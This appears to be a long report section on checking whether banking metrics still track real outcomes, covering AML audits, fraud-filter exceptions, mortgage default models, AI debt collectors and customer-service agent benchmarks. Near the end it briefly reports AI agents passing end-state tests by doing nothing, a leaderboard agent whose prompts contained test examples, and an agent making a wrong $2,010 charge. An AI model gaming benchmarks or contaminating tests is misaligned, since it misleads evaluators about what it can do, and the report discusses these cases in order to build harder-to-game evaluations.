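Supporters of automation can reply that human judgement was never a very good benchmark. In the money-laundering data analysed in *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2021), junior reviewers were right 75% of the time on average and senior reviewers 84%. For *An exploratory examination of anti-money laundering risk assessment* (2023), Ogbeide asked experts and novices to judge 12 cases that had ended in court. Both groups were overconfident, and the experts were slightly more so and were right slightly less often. The sample is small, and an acquittal does not prove innocence, but the result gives little reason to treat experts' opinions as the truth. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) also describes manually written suspicious activity reports as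 subjective and inconsistent.

A model that is right 85% of the time could therefore be an improvement on many analysts. But the same inconsistency makes agreement a worse measure of the model. If a model and an analyst make independent errors on yes-or-no decisions, then

agreement = a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m)

where a is the analyst's accuracy and m the model's. Two senior analysts with an accuracy of 84% would agree on only 73% of cases, and a perfect model would agree with either of them on 84%. A model that agreed with a senior analyst 95% of the time could be at most 89% accurate, because it would have to share most of the analyst's mistakes. Above a certain point, a higher agreement score is evidence against the model.

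Banks can reduce human error by combining several opinions, as long as reviewers form them separately. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis simulated reviewers who were each right 75% of the time and voted until one answer led by three votes. The result was correct in 96% of cases when the votes were independent, and in 88% when each reviewer had a 30% chance of repeating the previous vote. Analysts who all read the same model-written narrative before deciding may similarly lose some of the benefit.

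## How to detect that a metric no longer tracks its outcome

A bank has a metric for every case but learns the outcome of only some, a problem known as selective labels. If a fraud filter blocks a payment, for example, nobody finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed it. To check whether the metric still tracks the outcome, the bank needs outcomes for cases that the system did not select, or outcomes that arrive long after the metric. It can get them in five main ways, all of which have serious limits.

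### Random audits of unflagged cases

A bank can estimate what its monitoring system misses by picking unflagged customers at random and investigating them as thoroughly as if they had triggered an alert. The hypothetical bank with a million customers has 949,100 unflagged customers, of whom 50 are launderers. Suppose investigators check 3,000 of them and find nothing. When n random checks all come back clean, the statistician's "rule of three" gives the highest rate of missed cases that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

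highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ n

For 3,000 checks, this limit is 0.1%, or about 949 customers. The system caught 950 launderers, so the audit is consistent with a recall anywhere from 50% to 100%. To lower the limit from 949 to 50, the bank would need about 57,000 checks that find no launderers, more than the 50,900 alerts it already investigates. Even then, some checks would probably find launderers, because if there were 50 among the unflagged customers, 57,000 checks would find three on average. Scaling up from three gives the correct estimate of 50, but with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 146.

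Random audits require far fewer cases when failures are common. If 10% of the chats that a service bot marks as solved were actually unsolved, 300 successful calls to randomly chosen customers would be enough to estimate that share to within about 3.4 percentage points.

To detect rare failures, a bank has to audit more customers where failures are likely. Below-threshold testing does this, but it doesn't cover customers far below the cut-off. The bank can cover everyone by giving every unflagged customer some chance of an audit and raising that chance with the risk score. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed launderers are among the 19,100 unflagged customers with the highest scores, and the other ten are among the remaining 930,000. The bank audits 10% of the high-scoring group and 0.1% of the rest, or 2,840 customers in total. On average, it finds four launderers in the high-scoring group. Because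 it audited one in ten of that group, it multiplies by ten and estimates that the group contains 40. A random sample of 2,840 from all unflagged customers would have an 86% chance of including no launderers.

The ten low-scoring launderers remain a problem. The bank has about a 1% chance of auditing any of them. If it does audit one, that launderer stands for 1,000 and the estimate jumps to about 1,040. The estimate would be correct on average over many audits, but in a single audit it is usually somewhat too low and occasionally far too high. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for moderating online content, uses this kind of weighting to estimate how many bad items pass automatically, and limits the largest weights. A limit would make the bank's estimate more stable but too low on average.

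Weighted sampling also does little to rule out many misses among low-scoring customers. After 930 clean checks in that group, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 3,000 launderers there, compared with 949 in the whole bank after 3,000 purely random checks. The weighted audit is more informative only if the score already ranks launderers reasonably well, which is part of what the bank is trying to find out.

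A bank can rely less on the score by using other information to choose whom to audit. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on checking records that an AI model has labelled, recommends reading every record on which another data field disagrees with the model, plus a random sample of the rest. For a bank, the first group might be customers whom the police have asked about but whom the software scored as low-risk. The paper describes checking only flagged records as common practice, although such checks cannot find missed cases. A small audit may also be inconclusive. In one of the paper's tests, a pilot of 400 records found only four misses, too few for the paper's procedure to give a verdict.

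Varying the chance of an audit can also improve the next model. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates an insurer that updates its fraud model with the results of its investigations. Insurers typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud, and the simulations suggest that a model trained this way may never learn the true pattern, however much data it is trained on. The model appeared to learn the pattern when the insurer chose claims at random in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud, so that it was ten times as likely to investigate a claim at 20% as one at 2%. With this method, investigators spend some of their time on claims that are less likely to be fraudulent.

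All these calculations assume that investigators recognise every launderer they examine. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) points out that a fraud can go unrecorded because nobody audited the case or because the audit missed it. If investigators recognise only 60% of the launderers they examine, 3,000 clean checks are compatible with about 1,580 missed launderers instead of 949.

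If launderers have learned a bank's secret alert threshold and are gaming it, their transactions should bunch just below it. A bank can check for this without investigating anyone. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) tests for bunching by estimating what the distribution of transactions would look like if nobody were adapting to the threshold. The paper also found that the distribution did not shift when a bank changed its threshold. This is some evidence that launderers had not discovered the threshold, although a few could go undetected among many honest customers.

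### Deliberate exceptions

Auditing unflagged cases can reveal crimes that a system missed. To measure how often the system blocks honest customers, a bank can deliberately let through a small random share of the payments that its fraud filter would block, then wait to see whether the cardholders dispute them. Suppose the filter would block 50,000 payments a month, the bank lets through a random 1% of them, and 350 of those 500 prove legitimate. About 70% of the filter's decisions to block, or 35,000 a month, were therefore wrong, give or take about 2,000.

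The payments company Stripe has used this method. Manapat illustrates it with invented numbers in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018. A filter scores a million payments, 100,000 of them above the blocking threshold. Stripe lets through 5% of the 100,000, and 4,000 of these 5,000 payments turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 high-scoring payments, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below the threshold and go through as usual.

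recall = 80,000 ÷ (80,000 + 10,000) = 89%

Without the exceptions, Stripe would have seen only the 10,000 frauds that its filter missed.

Exceptions also prevent a false impression of drift. Manapat describes a model that performed much worse in tests when Stripe retrained it a year after launch, with the same inputs and method. He attributes the drop mainly to the filter, more than to changes in fraudsters' behaviour, because the payments it had blocked were missing from the new training data. According to the abstract of a Stripe talk at the PyData conference, new models trained in this way would "forget" how to detect the fraud that older models had blocked.

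A bank does not have to let through the same share of every kind of payment. It can make more exceptions near the threshold, where it is least certain, and very few at the highest scores, where most payments are fraudulent. It then has to correct for the different chances with inverse-probability weighting:

weight of a payment = 1 ÷ the chance that the bank would let it through

Suppose that 40,000 of the 50,000 payments are borderline and 10,000 have very high scores.

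| | Borderline | Very high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the filter would block | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of an exception | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| Exceptions | 500 | 10 |
| Exceptions that prove legitimate | 425 | 1 |
| Weight of each exception | 80 | 1,000 |
| Estimated wrong decisions | 34,000 | 1,000 |

The total is again 35,000, but the bank has let through only 84 frauds, compared with 150 at a uniform 1%. If the bank forgot to apply the weights, it would conclude that 426 of 510 decisions were wrong, an error rate of 84% instead of 70%. The bank can also use the same records to estimate how other thresholds or models would have performed, without running a new experiment for each.

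Large weights make the estimates unstable, just as they do in audits. Stripe measured its filter's precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, and the figures jumped when a single payment with a very large weight entered or left the window. Payments are also not independent, because a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat therefore recommends letting through or blocking each checkout session as a whole.

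The exceptions cost money, and Manapat suggests setting a budget for the losses, such as $10,000 a month. If the average fraud costs $200, the 84 frauds in the table would cost $16,800, compared with $30,000 for the uniform 1%. The bank would have to weigh that loss against the value of knowing that it turns away about 35,000 honest payments a month.

A bank may not test its money-laundering alerts by ignoring a random 1% of them, because it has a legal duty to report suspicious transactions. Jensen and Iosifidis note that, from a bank's perspective, almost any dealing with criminal proceeds counts as laundering, whatever the intent. The bank would also learn very little from the test because, unlike with card fraud, no cardholder would complain about the cases it ignored. It can instead investigate additional customers at random.

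### Planted and synthetic cases

When a bank cannot determine the right answer for real cases, it can test its process on invented cases for which it knows the answer. It might add 200 invented launderers to its data and track them through the whole process. If the software flags 150 and investigators decide to report 120 of those, the software's recall on these cases is 75% and the recall of the whole process is 60%. The bank has to remove the invented cases before anyone files a report on them, and keep them out of the training data.

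Researchers can go further and simulate all the customers. The model in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* raised 72 alerts on 1.43 million labelled test transactions, and 64 of the alerts were correct. A bank that saw only these alerts would calculate a precision of 89%. The researchers had labels for every transaction, so they could also count the 1,633 laundering transactions that the model missed, which puts its recall at under 4%. A second model had slightly better precision, at 91%, but caught five fewer laundering transactions. Simple rules caught 525, or 31%, but raised about 150,000 alerts.

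*Project Hertha* (2025), by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, used a much larger simulation, with 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million transactions over one year. It included 2,000 planted money-laundering schemes of ten types, and about 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were illicit. The project mainly tested whether the operator of a payment system, who sees transfers between all banks but knows little about the customers, could help banks find criminals.

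The team trained the models on the first nine months of data and tested them on the last three. It withheld all examples of three of the ten types from the training data to find out how well the models would cope with new methods.

| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks with the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types | 33% | 31% | 41% |
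| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Every model flagged 1% of accounts, so none could find more illicit accounts simply by flagging more. About 1% of accounts were illicit, about as many as each model flagged, so precision was close to recall. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts, and about 56% of their flags were false.

A bank that tests its software only on familiar schemes can overestimate how well it will detect new ones. In a test with only the seven known types, the banks' recall would have been 52%, but they found just a third of the accounts in the new schemes. The models also scored around 90% on some types and close to zero on others, on a measure that combines precision and recall across all possible thresholds, so a bank can learn little from a single average about which crimes it is missing.

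Real criminals could be harder to detect than even the results on the new types suggest. One of the three new types shared its basic pattern of transfers, called a "stack", with a type in the training data. The team also modelled the schemes on published reports and experts' advice, and left out business accounts. The 44% is therefore useful for comparing detection methods, but it is not an estimate of how much laundering real banks catch.

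Planted test cases can also become a target. If a bank tunes its software on the same planted money-laundering cases every year, the software's recall on those cases will rise whether or not it catches more real launderers. The bank needs new cases, preferably from someone who did not build the software.

### Randomised comparison groups

Knowing which borrowers repaid is not enough for a lender to tell whether an automated debt collector recovers more money than human collectors would. The lender also needs a randomly chosen comparison group, as it does when evaluating a service bot. When it measures the results can matter as much as random assignment. For a service bot, it might count repeat contacts over several weeks.

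*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied an online lender in China that used AI and human callers to pursue late payments. Each month the company took a random 10% of the larger debts of borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. AI callers handled half of these from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and human callers took over on the sixth. Human callers handled the other half throughout. The researchers measured total repayments, adjusted for the time value of money, as a share of the amount overdue.

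| Days after the due date | Shortfall in repayments when AI called first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 percentage points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 0.7 points |

By day 5, AI callers had recovered about a quarter less than people. Nearly all of the shortfall had disappeared by day 30, after people had taken over, but the remaining gap barely closed over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments. Among those whom only people had called, 60% missed their next monthly payment, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher for those whom AI had called first. A year later the difference was still 1.3 points. A manager who looked only at the day 30 results might conclude that starting with AI did almost no harm, and a measure of how much the company recovered on the original debt would omit the later missed payments.

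The company left almost all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with AI callers instead of handing them to people, so Choi's team compared debts just below that limit with debts just above it. The shortfall for debts left with AI callers reached 9 points after about a month and was still 5 points after a year.

The company also had a quicker proxy, the borrower's promise to pay. In the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to make a promise to an AI caller than to a person. By the end of the day, they had also kept promises to AI about 20 points less often. Promises were therefore more weakly linked to repayment when the caller was an AI, and counting them would have understated the difference between the two kinds of caller. Human callers also had a reason to record promises that nobody had made, since a promise let them keep the case for longer. The company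 deducted 300 yuan for each false record, from an average monthly salary of about 5,000 yuan.

An early measure can exaggerate an improvement. A 2021 upgrade to the AI raised repayments over the first five days by 3 points, but the new version had collected the easier debts. People then recovered about 3 points less on day 6, so the total hardly changed.

Choi and colleagues suggest that contact with an AI did lasting damage to the borrower's relationship with the company. They found that weekend calls and calls by inexperienced staff also recovered less at first, but that gap disappeared within days. But these human callers still did much better than the AI, so the researchers could not rule out that an equally ineffective person would have caused the same damage.

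These callers are also a poor guide to current AI because they followed scripts, spoke in an obviously synthetic voice and predated today's language models. A modern caller might do better or worse, and a lender would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

A lender needs a large experiment to detect a small late effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-percentage-point difference in the share of borrowers who pay, it needs fewer than 300 people in each group. For a 1.3-point difference, it needs about 22,000 in each. The lender also has to wait for the results, and the system may change in the meantime. Choi's data cover six versions of the AI caller in less than two years, so a one-year result would often have applied to a version the company no longer used.

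### Predicted and realised outcomes by cohort

A system that predicts a probability makes a claim that the bank can check later. The bank stores each prediction when it makes the decision, groups the cases into cohorts by date, and waits until every case in a cohort has had the same amount of time to go wrong. It then compares

expected defaults = sum of the predicted probabilities

with the number of borrowers who actually defaulted. If 10,000 loans have an average predicted default rate of 6%, the bank should expect 600 defaults. If the loans default independently, chance alone would usually keep the number between about 550 and 650, so 800 defaults would be a clear sign that the model no longer fits.

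Waiting time matters because outcomes arrive late, a problem known as delayed labels. In a hypothetical example, a lender counts defaults per 1,000 loans in three cohorts.

| Loans issued | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 24 months | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months ago | 10 | 25 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 months ago | 15 | 38 | – | 38 |
| 6 months ago | 20 | – | – | 20 |

The lender's newest loans are defaulting twice as often as its oldest loans did at the same age, even though the newest look the safest by the totals in the last column. The six-month figures are an early warning, although early defaults are themselves a proxy for later ones.

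How long to wait for an outcome depends on how it is discovered. Manapat allows 60 days for cardholders to dispute a payment, so a fraud model that goes live on 31 December was trained on no payments from November or December. Loan defaults can take years to appear. Money laundering has no natural deadline because no victim reports it, so a bank that labels a customer "clean" after a year knows only that no laundering has been detected so far.

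### How securitisation broke default models

American mortgage lending before the financial crisis is a well-documented case of predictions diverging from outcomes. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examines subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weaker credit) issued between 1997 and 2006. Over that period, lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. They securitised about 35% of subprime loans from 1997 to 2000 and about 70% from 2001 onwards.

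Investors could see "hard" information about a loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. They could not verify "soft" information, such as a loan officer's impression that the borrower might soon lose their job or that someone had inflated the valuation. A lender that keeps a loan has reason to pay for soft information because it bears the loss if the borrower defaults, but a lender that sells the loan gets the same price whether or not it collects that information. Rajan and colleagues argue in the 2015 version of their paper that lenders therefore had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported measures, even when other information suggested a weaker borrower.

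Interest rates support this account. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in the rates lenders charged. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders were paying less attention to everything else.

The researchers then trained a default model on loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. Among loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. Borrowers with a given credit score had become riskier because lenders no longer turned away those whose problems did not appear in the score, so the scores themselves were not necessarily wrong. This is proxy drift under changed incentives, and it includes some gaming by lenders who knew which measures investors would check.

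Retraining the model every year reduced the error but did not remove it.

| Loans issued in | Trained on 1997–2000 | Retrained every year | Retrained, with actual house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 points too low | 8.3 points too low | 4.9 points too low |
| 2006 | 25.5 points too low | 15.1 points too low | 6.1 points too low |

A real lender would have done worse than the middle column shows because of delayed labels. The retrained model predicted defaults on loans from 2005 using loans issued up to 2004, but the two-year outcomes of those earlier loans were complete only at the end of 2006. At the start of 2005, a lender would have had complete outcomes only for loans issued up to 2002.

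### Telling drift from an economic shock

House prices began to fall while borrowers were still repaying the later loans, so a model could have failed even if lenders had not changed their behaviour. Rajan, Seru and Vig used four checks to separate the effect of falling prices from that of lenders' behaviour, and a bank could adapt these checks to other metrics.

- **Timing.** The model already underestimated defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when house prices were still rising over the following two years.
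- **A quiet period.** If the method itself produced errors, they should also appear when incentives were stable. For loans with little documentation, models trained on the earliest years predicted defaults in 1999 and 2000 with an average error close to zero.
- **A comparison group.** Some borrowers had fully documented their income and assets, which left less for soft information to add. Lenders made both kinds of loan in largely the same areas, so a local shock should have affected both. From 2003, the errors were larger for loans with little documentation.
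- **The shock itself.** The researchers gave the model the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known. The error fell by about 40% for loans from 2005 and 60% for those from 2006, and the rest remained.

The comparison group is probably the most useful of these for a bank, because the bank does not have to list everything that changed in the economy. But it must assume that both groups respond to a shock in the same way. Borrowers who could not document their income may have been more vulnerable to a downturn, although this would not easily explain the errors from years when prices were rising.

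Later evidence suggests that securitisation is only part of the explanation. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested default models on millions of American mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016, including many that lenders had kept or sold to government-backed buyers. Private securitisation of the kind Rajan's team studied collapsed around 2008, but the models continued to fail on loans from other years. Both a traditional statistical model and a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, failed in this way.

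Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to a changing link between what a lender knows when it makes a loan and what happens to the borrower afterwards. For example, a small deposit is much riskier before house prices fall than before they rise. Default rates ranged from about 12% for loans issued in 2007 to 1.4% for home-purchase loans issued in 2015, so the year a lender collected its training data made a large difference.

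The two studies are compatible, because lenders' incentives could have changed before 2007 and the economy could have kept changing after that. But Kiefer and Mayock's results mean that a gap between predicted and actual defaults is not by itself evidence of gaming, or even of a change in how lenders choose borrowers.

The cause affects what a bank should do next. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on loans from a mix of good and bad years generally made the traditional model more stable but did little for the random forest. Such a mix would not help much if lenders had stopped collecting soft information, because they would have screened the earlier borrowers more carefully. In that case, the bank would have to restore the screening or find another way to measure what lenders used to learn from it.

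## How to make metrics harder to game

Audits and experiments can show that a metric no longer tracks the outcome it is meant to measure, but often only after staff, vendors or criminals have exploited it for months. A bank can also choose its metrics, and who controls them, so that the easiest way to score well is to improve the outcome.

### A floor under recall

Many of the ways to improve a metric make something else worse, as when a higher alert threshold cuts false alerts but misses more launderers. A bank can therefore pair each metric with one that would reveal the damage. In the strictest version, the second metric is a condition that every system has to meet:

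minimise false alerts, subject to recall ≥ floor

Suppose two vendors offer systems to the hypothetical bank with 1,000 launderers among its million customers, and the bank sets a floor of 80%.

| | System A | System B | System A with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 600 | 880 | 880 |
| False alerts | 5,400 | 16,720 | 34,320 |
| False discovery rate | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Recall | 60% | 88% | 88% |
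| Meets the 80% floor | No | Yes | Yes |

The bank has to reject System A because of the floor. Otherwise, System A would easily beat System B, since it raises about a third as many false alerts. It raises so few only because its threshold is so high. The vendor could lower the threshold until System A also caught 880 launderers, but System A would then raise twice as many false alerts as System B.

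A real bank cannot observe the recall in this table, so it has to estimate it from cases that did not come from its own alerts. Suppose the police have identified 200 launderers among its past customers through informants and victims' complaints. The bank runs both systems on those customers' old transactions. System A flags 120 of them and System B flags 176, so their estimated recall is 60% (95% confidence interval 53–67%) and 88% (83–92%). System A would have scored 100% if the bank had tested it only on launderers it had caught.

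The bank should compare its minimum acceptable score with the lower end of the confidence interval. A system that catches 18 of 20 known launderers has an estimated recall of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 97%, so the system would fail any minimum above 70%. This rule gives vendors and managers a reason to want larger tests, whereas a rule based on the estimate alone would let a system pass through luck on a small test.

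A floor has weaknesses of its own:

- Launderers whom the police find through complaints may differ from those about whom nobody complains.
- A vendor who sees the test cases can tune its system to them.
- A bank whose recall is 95% has no incentive to keep it there if the floor is 80%.
- An average above the floor can hide poor detection of a rare crime, and a separate floor for each crime requires enough cases of each.
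- Investigators can still lower the count of false alerts by relabelling them, so it is safer to minimise all alerts or the hours spent on them.

The evidence for recall floors is indirect. U.S. Bank's managers could end the below-threshold tests and keep the caps because no target depended on the results. With a floor, a bank that stops measuring recall can no longer show that its system is acceptable.

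### Checking the end state

When a service bot can change accounts, a bank can check whether each account ended up as it should have, which is a closer measure of the outcome than a rating. The τ-bench family of tests, from the customer-service software company Sierra, works this way. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a set of banking tasks called τ-Banking.

In each task, one language model plays a customer with a hidden goal and another acts as the bank's agent. The agent must search about 700 policy documents for the rules and tools it needs, then update the customer's records. Software compares the final database with an answer prepared in advance. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that 96 of the 97 tasks need no language model as a judge, so the agent can't raise its score on them by sounding cheerful or confident, as it might in a satisfaction survey.

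Sierra said in an earlier post that about 63 percentage points of headroom remained on τ-Banking, which implies a best score of around 37%. The research firm Artificial Analysis has since listed Qwen3.8 Max first in its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The benchmark has only 97 tasks, so the margin of error on a single run is about ten points and the order of these three means little.

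An average success rate also does not measure how reliable an agent is. The benchmark's main measure is therefore pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k independent attempts. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would solve about 6% of them in all four of four attempts. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks would have the same average but a pass^4 of 50%, and the bank could use it for that half and give the rest to staff.

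End-state tests have known flaws. In one τ-bench airline task, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. The correct database is the unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing at all also passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. If another agent scored 60% on the airline tasks, including all of those 38%, it would have solved only

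(60 − 38) ÷ (100 − 38) = 35%

of the tasks that required it to do something. Running a do-nothing agent costs almost nothing, so a bank can do it before trusting any test of this kind.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that an empty run satisfies 5 of the 115 retail tasks. But when the researchers corrupted one database change in a successful run, the run's score fell from 1 to 0, so the check does catch wrong changes.

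The prepared answers can be wrong too. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page hosted at Princeton University, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answers or contradictory policies. A better agent can lose points on such tasks by answering correctly.

A pass rate also treats all failures alike. In logs from the airline tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found an agent that charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method when the customer's budget was $1,000. Suppose two bank agents each solve 50 of 100 cases. The first refers the remaining 50 to staff, while the second refers 40 and makes wrong changes to ten accounts. Both score 50%, so the bank should report wrong changes separately.

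Newer tests check more than the final record:

- *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) looks for side effects, such as changes to an unrelated customer's records, and examines what the agent told the customer.
- *CXBench* (2026) adds requirements linked to statutes. In its banking tasks, these include getting the customer's explicit confirmation.
- *Bank-World* (2026) has 50 tasks in which agents post transactions, update records and write to colleagues. In one of them, the agent is preparing a refund but lacks instructions from an account's co-owner, so it has to ask another department for them. It does not have to receive an answer to pass.

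Live customer conversations have no prepared answer to check against. To use the method on them, a bank would have to sample conversations and have reviewers work out the correct result from the bank's policies, preferably before they see what the bot did. This is slow, and it works best for requests that change an account, because a wrong explanation of a fee leaves the account in the same state as a good one.

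### Short-term measures checked against long-term outcomes

Some outcomes take too long for a bank to wait for them. A bank that wants to know whether a new service bot will drive customers away may have to decide within weeks, although customers may take two years to leave. The economist Susan Athey and co-authors proposed combining several short-term measures into a surrogate index, a prediction of the long-term outcome. It works in two steps:

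1. The bank uses old records, for which it knows the long-term outcome, to learn how that outcome depends on short-term measures and customers' characteristics.
2. It runs a short randomised experiment with the new bot, calculates the prediction for each customer, and compares the averages of the two groups.

Suppose a bank's old records give this index:

chance of staying two years = 70% + 15 points if the customer does not call again within 30 days + 5 points if the customer gives a good rating

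In the experiment, the new bot raises the share of customers who do not call again from 60% to 70%, and the share who give a good rating from 50% to 60%. The estimated effect is

0.10 × 15 + 0.10 × 5 = 2 points

so the bank expects to keep 83.5% of these customers instead of 81.5%.

The key assumption, surrogacy, is that once the bank knows a customer's short-term measures and characteristics, knowing which bot the customer used doesn't improve the prediction of the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further assumptions. Assignment to a bot in the experiment must be as good as random among customers with the same characteristics, and the link between short-term measures and the outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the old records.

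A new policy can break surrogacy by changing what a short-term measure means. In the old records, most customers who did not call again had no further problem. If the new bot is so frustrating that some of them have given up, they are more likely to leave. Suppose that this lowers the chance of staying by six points, on average, among the 70% who do not call again. The true effect of the bot is then

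2 − 0.70 × 6 = −2.2 points

and the bank loses customers although every short-term measure improved. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. At the Chinese lender that Choi and colleagues studied, an index based on borrowers' promises to human callers would have overestimated what the AI would recover, because promises to the AI were worth less.

Loyal customers may give better ratings and also stay longer, even if the ratings have no influence on their decision to stay. The old records would then exaggerate how much better ratings improve retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of hidden influence leads to overestimates of the long-term effect. Randomising the new experiment does not help, because the error is in the old data.

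There is some good evidence for the method. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested it on a newspaper's offers to its subscribers and tracked what they paid over 18 months. After the first month, the estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Choosing offers to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the newspaper's existing policy. A bank could run the same check by keeping its two groups of customers apart for two years. But an index that works for one policy may not work for the next, particularly if the next changes how customers can reach the bank.

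Companies do not always mean the same thing by "surrogate index". In *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, participants also used it informally for a short-term effect multiplied by a conversion factor. This conversion cannot correct a misleading metric. If the worse of two bots has the higher satisfaction score, it will still have the higher score after both are multiplied by the same factor.

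### Decision rules that anticipate manipulation

A lender usually trains its credit model on people who did not know how the model would judge them. Once applicants learn the rule, some of them change their behaviour, and the lender retrains the model, which gives them a new rule to learn. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, propose a model that takes this reaction into account from the start. In their approach, each behaviour has a cost of manipulation, and people change it more if the rule gives it more weight:

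observed behaviour = usual behaviour + weight in the rule ÷ cost of changing the behaviour

The method chooses the weights that will predict best after people have reacted to them. It tends to rely less on behaviour that is easy to fake, even if that behaviour was the best predictor in the old data.

Gaming does damage when some applicants can raise a measure more than others, because a high score may then reflect skill at gaming. If everyone could raise the measure by the same amount, the ranking of applicants would not change and the lender could subtract the increase. In a hypothetical example, a lender can predict income from either of two kinds of phone use.

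| | Easy to change | Hard to change |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true income signal | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of ordinary noise | 1 | 3 |
| Variance added by gaming | 5 | 0 |
| Variation explained before gaming | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |
| Variation explained after gaming | 1 ÷ 7 = 14% | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |

A lender that looked only at old data would choose the first measure, and one that expected gaming would choose the second. The example assumes that skill at gaming is unrelated to income.

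Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested their method in a field experiment in Kenya, where lenders use data from customers' phones to assess them for small loans. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers offered them money for changing particular behaviours, which revealed how hard each one was to manipulate. They then paid participants according to how an algorithm classified them, for instance as having a high income, and told some of them how the algorithm worked. When participants knew how the algorithm worked, the model that accounted for manipulation predicted better than one trained in the standard way.

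The result matters because secrecy is the usual defence against gaming, and a lender with a robust rule needs it less. But the method depends on knowing how hard each behaviour is to fake, which can change. An app that imitated a wealthy person's phone use would make every behaviour in such a model easy to fake. A bank also cannot pay launderers to reveal how easily they could alter their payments, so it would have to estimate this from past cases, which include only the launderers it caught.

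Borrowers sometimes improve their scores by becoming safer customers, for example by permanently reducing their debts. A rule that gave debt little weight because borrowers can change it would remove a useful incentive to reduce it.

### Separating the people who benefit from the people who measure

No formula helps much if the people rewarded for a metric can change how the bank calculates it. At U.S. Bank, the manager of the monitoring software also wrote its validations. At the Chinese lender, callers themselves recorded the promises that let them keep a case longer.

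If a manager's bonus depends on fewer alerts, a bank can have someone else set the alert threshold, and have the model validated by people other than that manager and the developers. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls such scrutiny "effective challenge". Reviewers need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get something changed.

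Separating the people who check a system from those who build it often fails because the checkers lack authority. U.S. Bank's anti-money-laundering officer, for example, could warn a senior colleague about understaffing but not force a change. Validators can also be formally independent while sharing a boss and a bonus target with the developers. Separation also has a drawback, because the people who built a system usually know it best, and an outsider may need their help to find its weaknesses.

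Banks can also make gaming less rewarding by withholding or rotating some metrics. Suppose a team's quarterly bonus of $1,000 depends on one metric. Gaming it takes effort worth $300, while improving the service takes effort worth $800, so the team does better by gaming. If the bank instead tracks five metrics and picks one at random at the end of the quarter to decide the bonus, gaming a single metric earns $200 on average, less than the $300 of effort it takes.

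| | Cost | Expected bonus | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game one metric | $300 | $200 | −$100 |
| Game all five | $1,500 | $1,000 | −$500 |
| Improve the service, which raises all five | $800 | $1,000 | $200 |

The scheme works because a better service raises all five metrics, while each trick raises only one. The draw would also discourage a real improvement that raised only one metric. Staff may also resent a bonus that depends partly on chance, and they cannot learn from a score that the bank hides.

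Secrecy is most valuable for test cases. In December 2025, *TAU-bench Airline*, another leaderboard at Princeton, removed one agent's results because the agent's prompts contained examples from the test. A bank that publishes its test cases, or gives a vendor the same ones every year, risks the same problem even if nobody intends to cheat.

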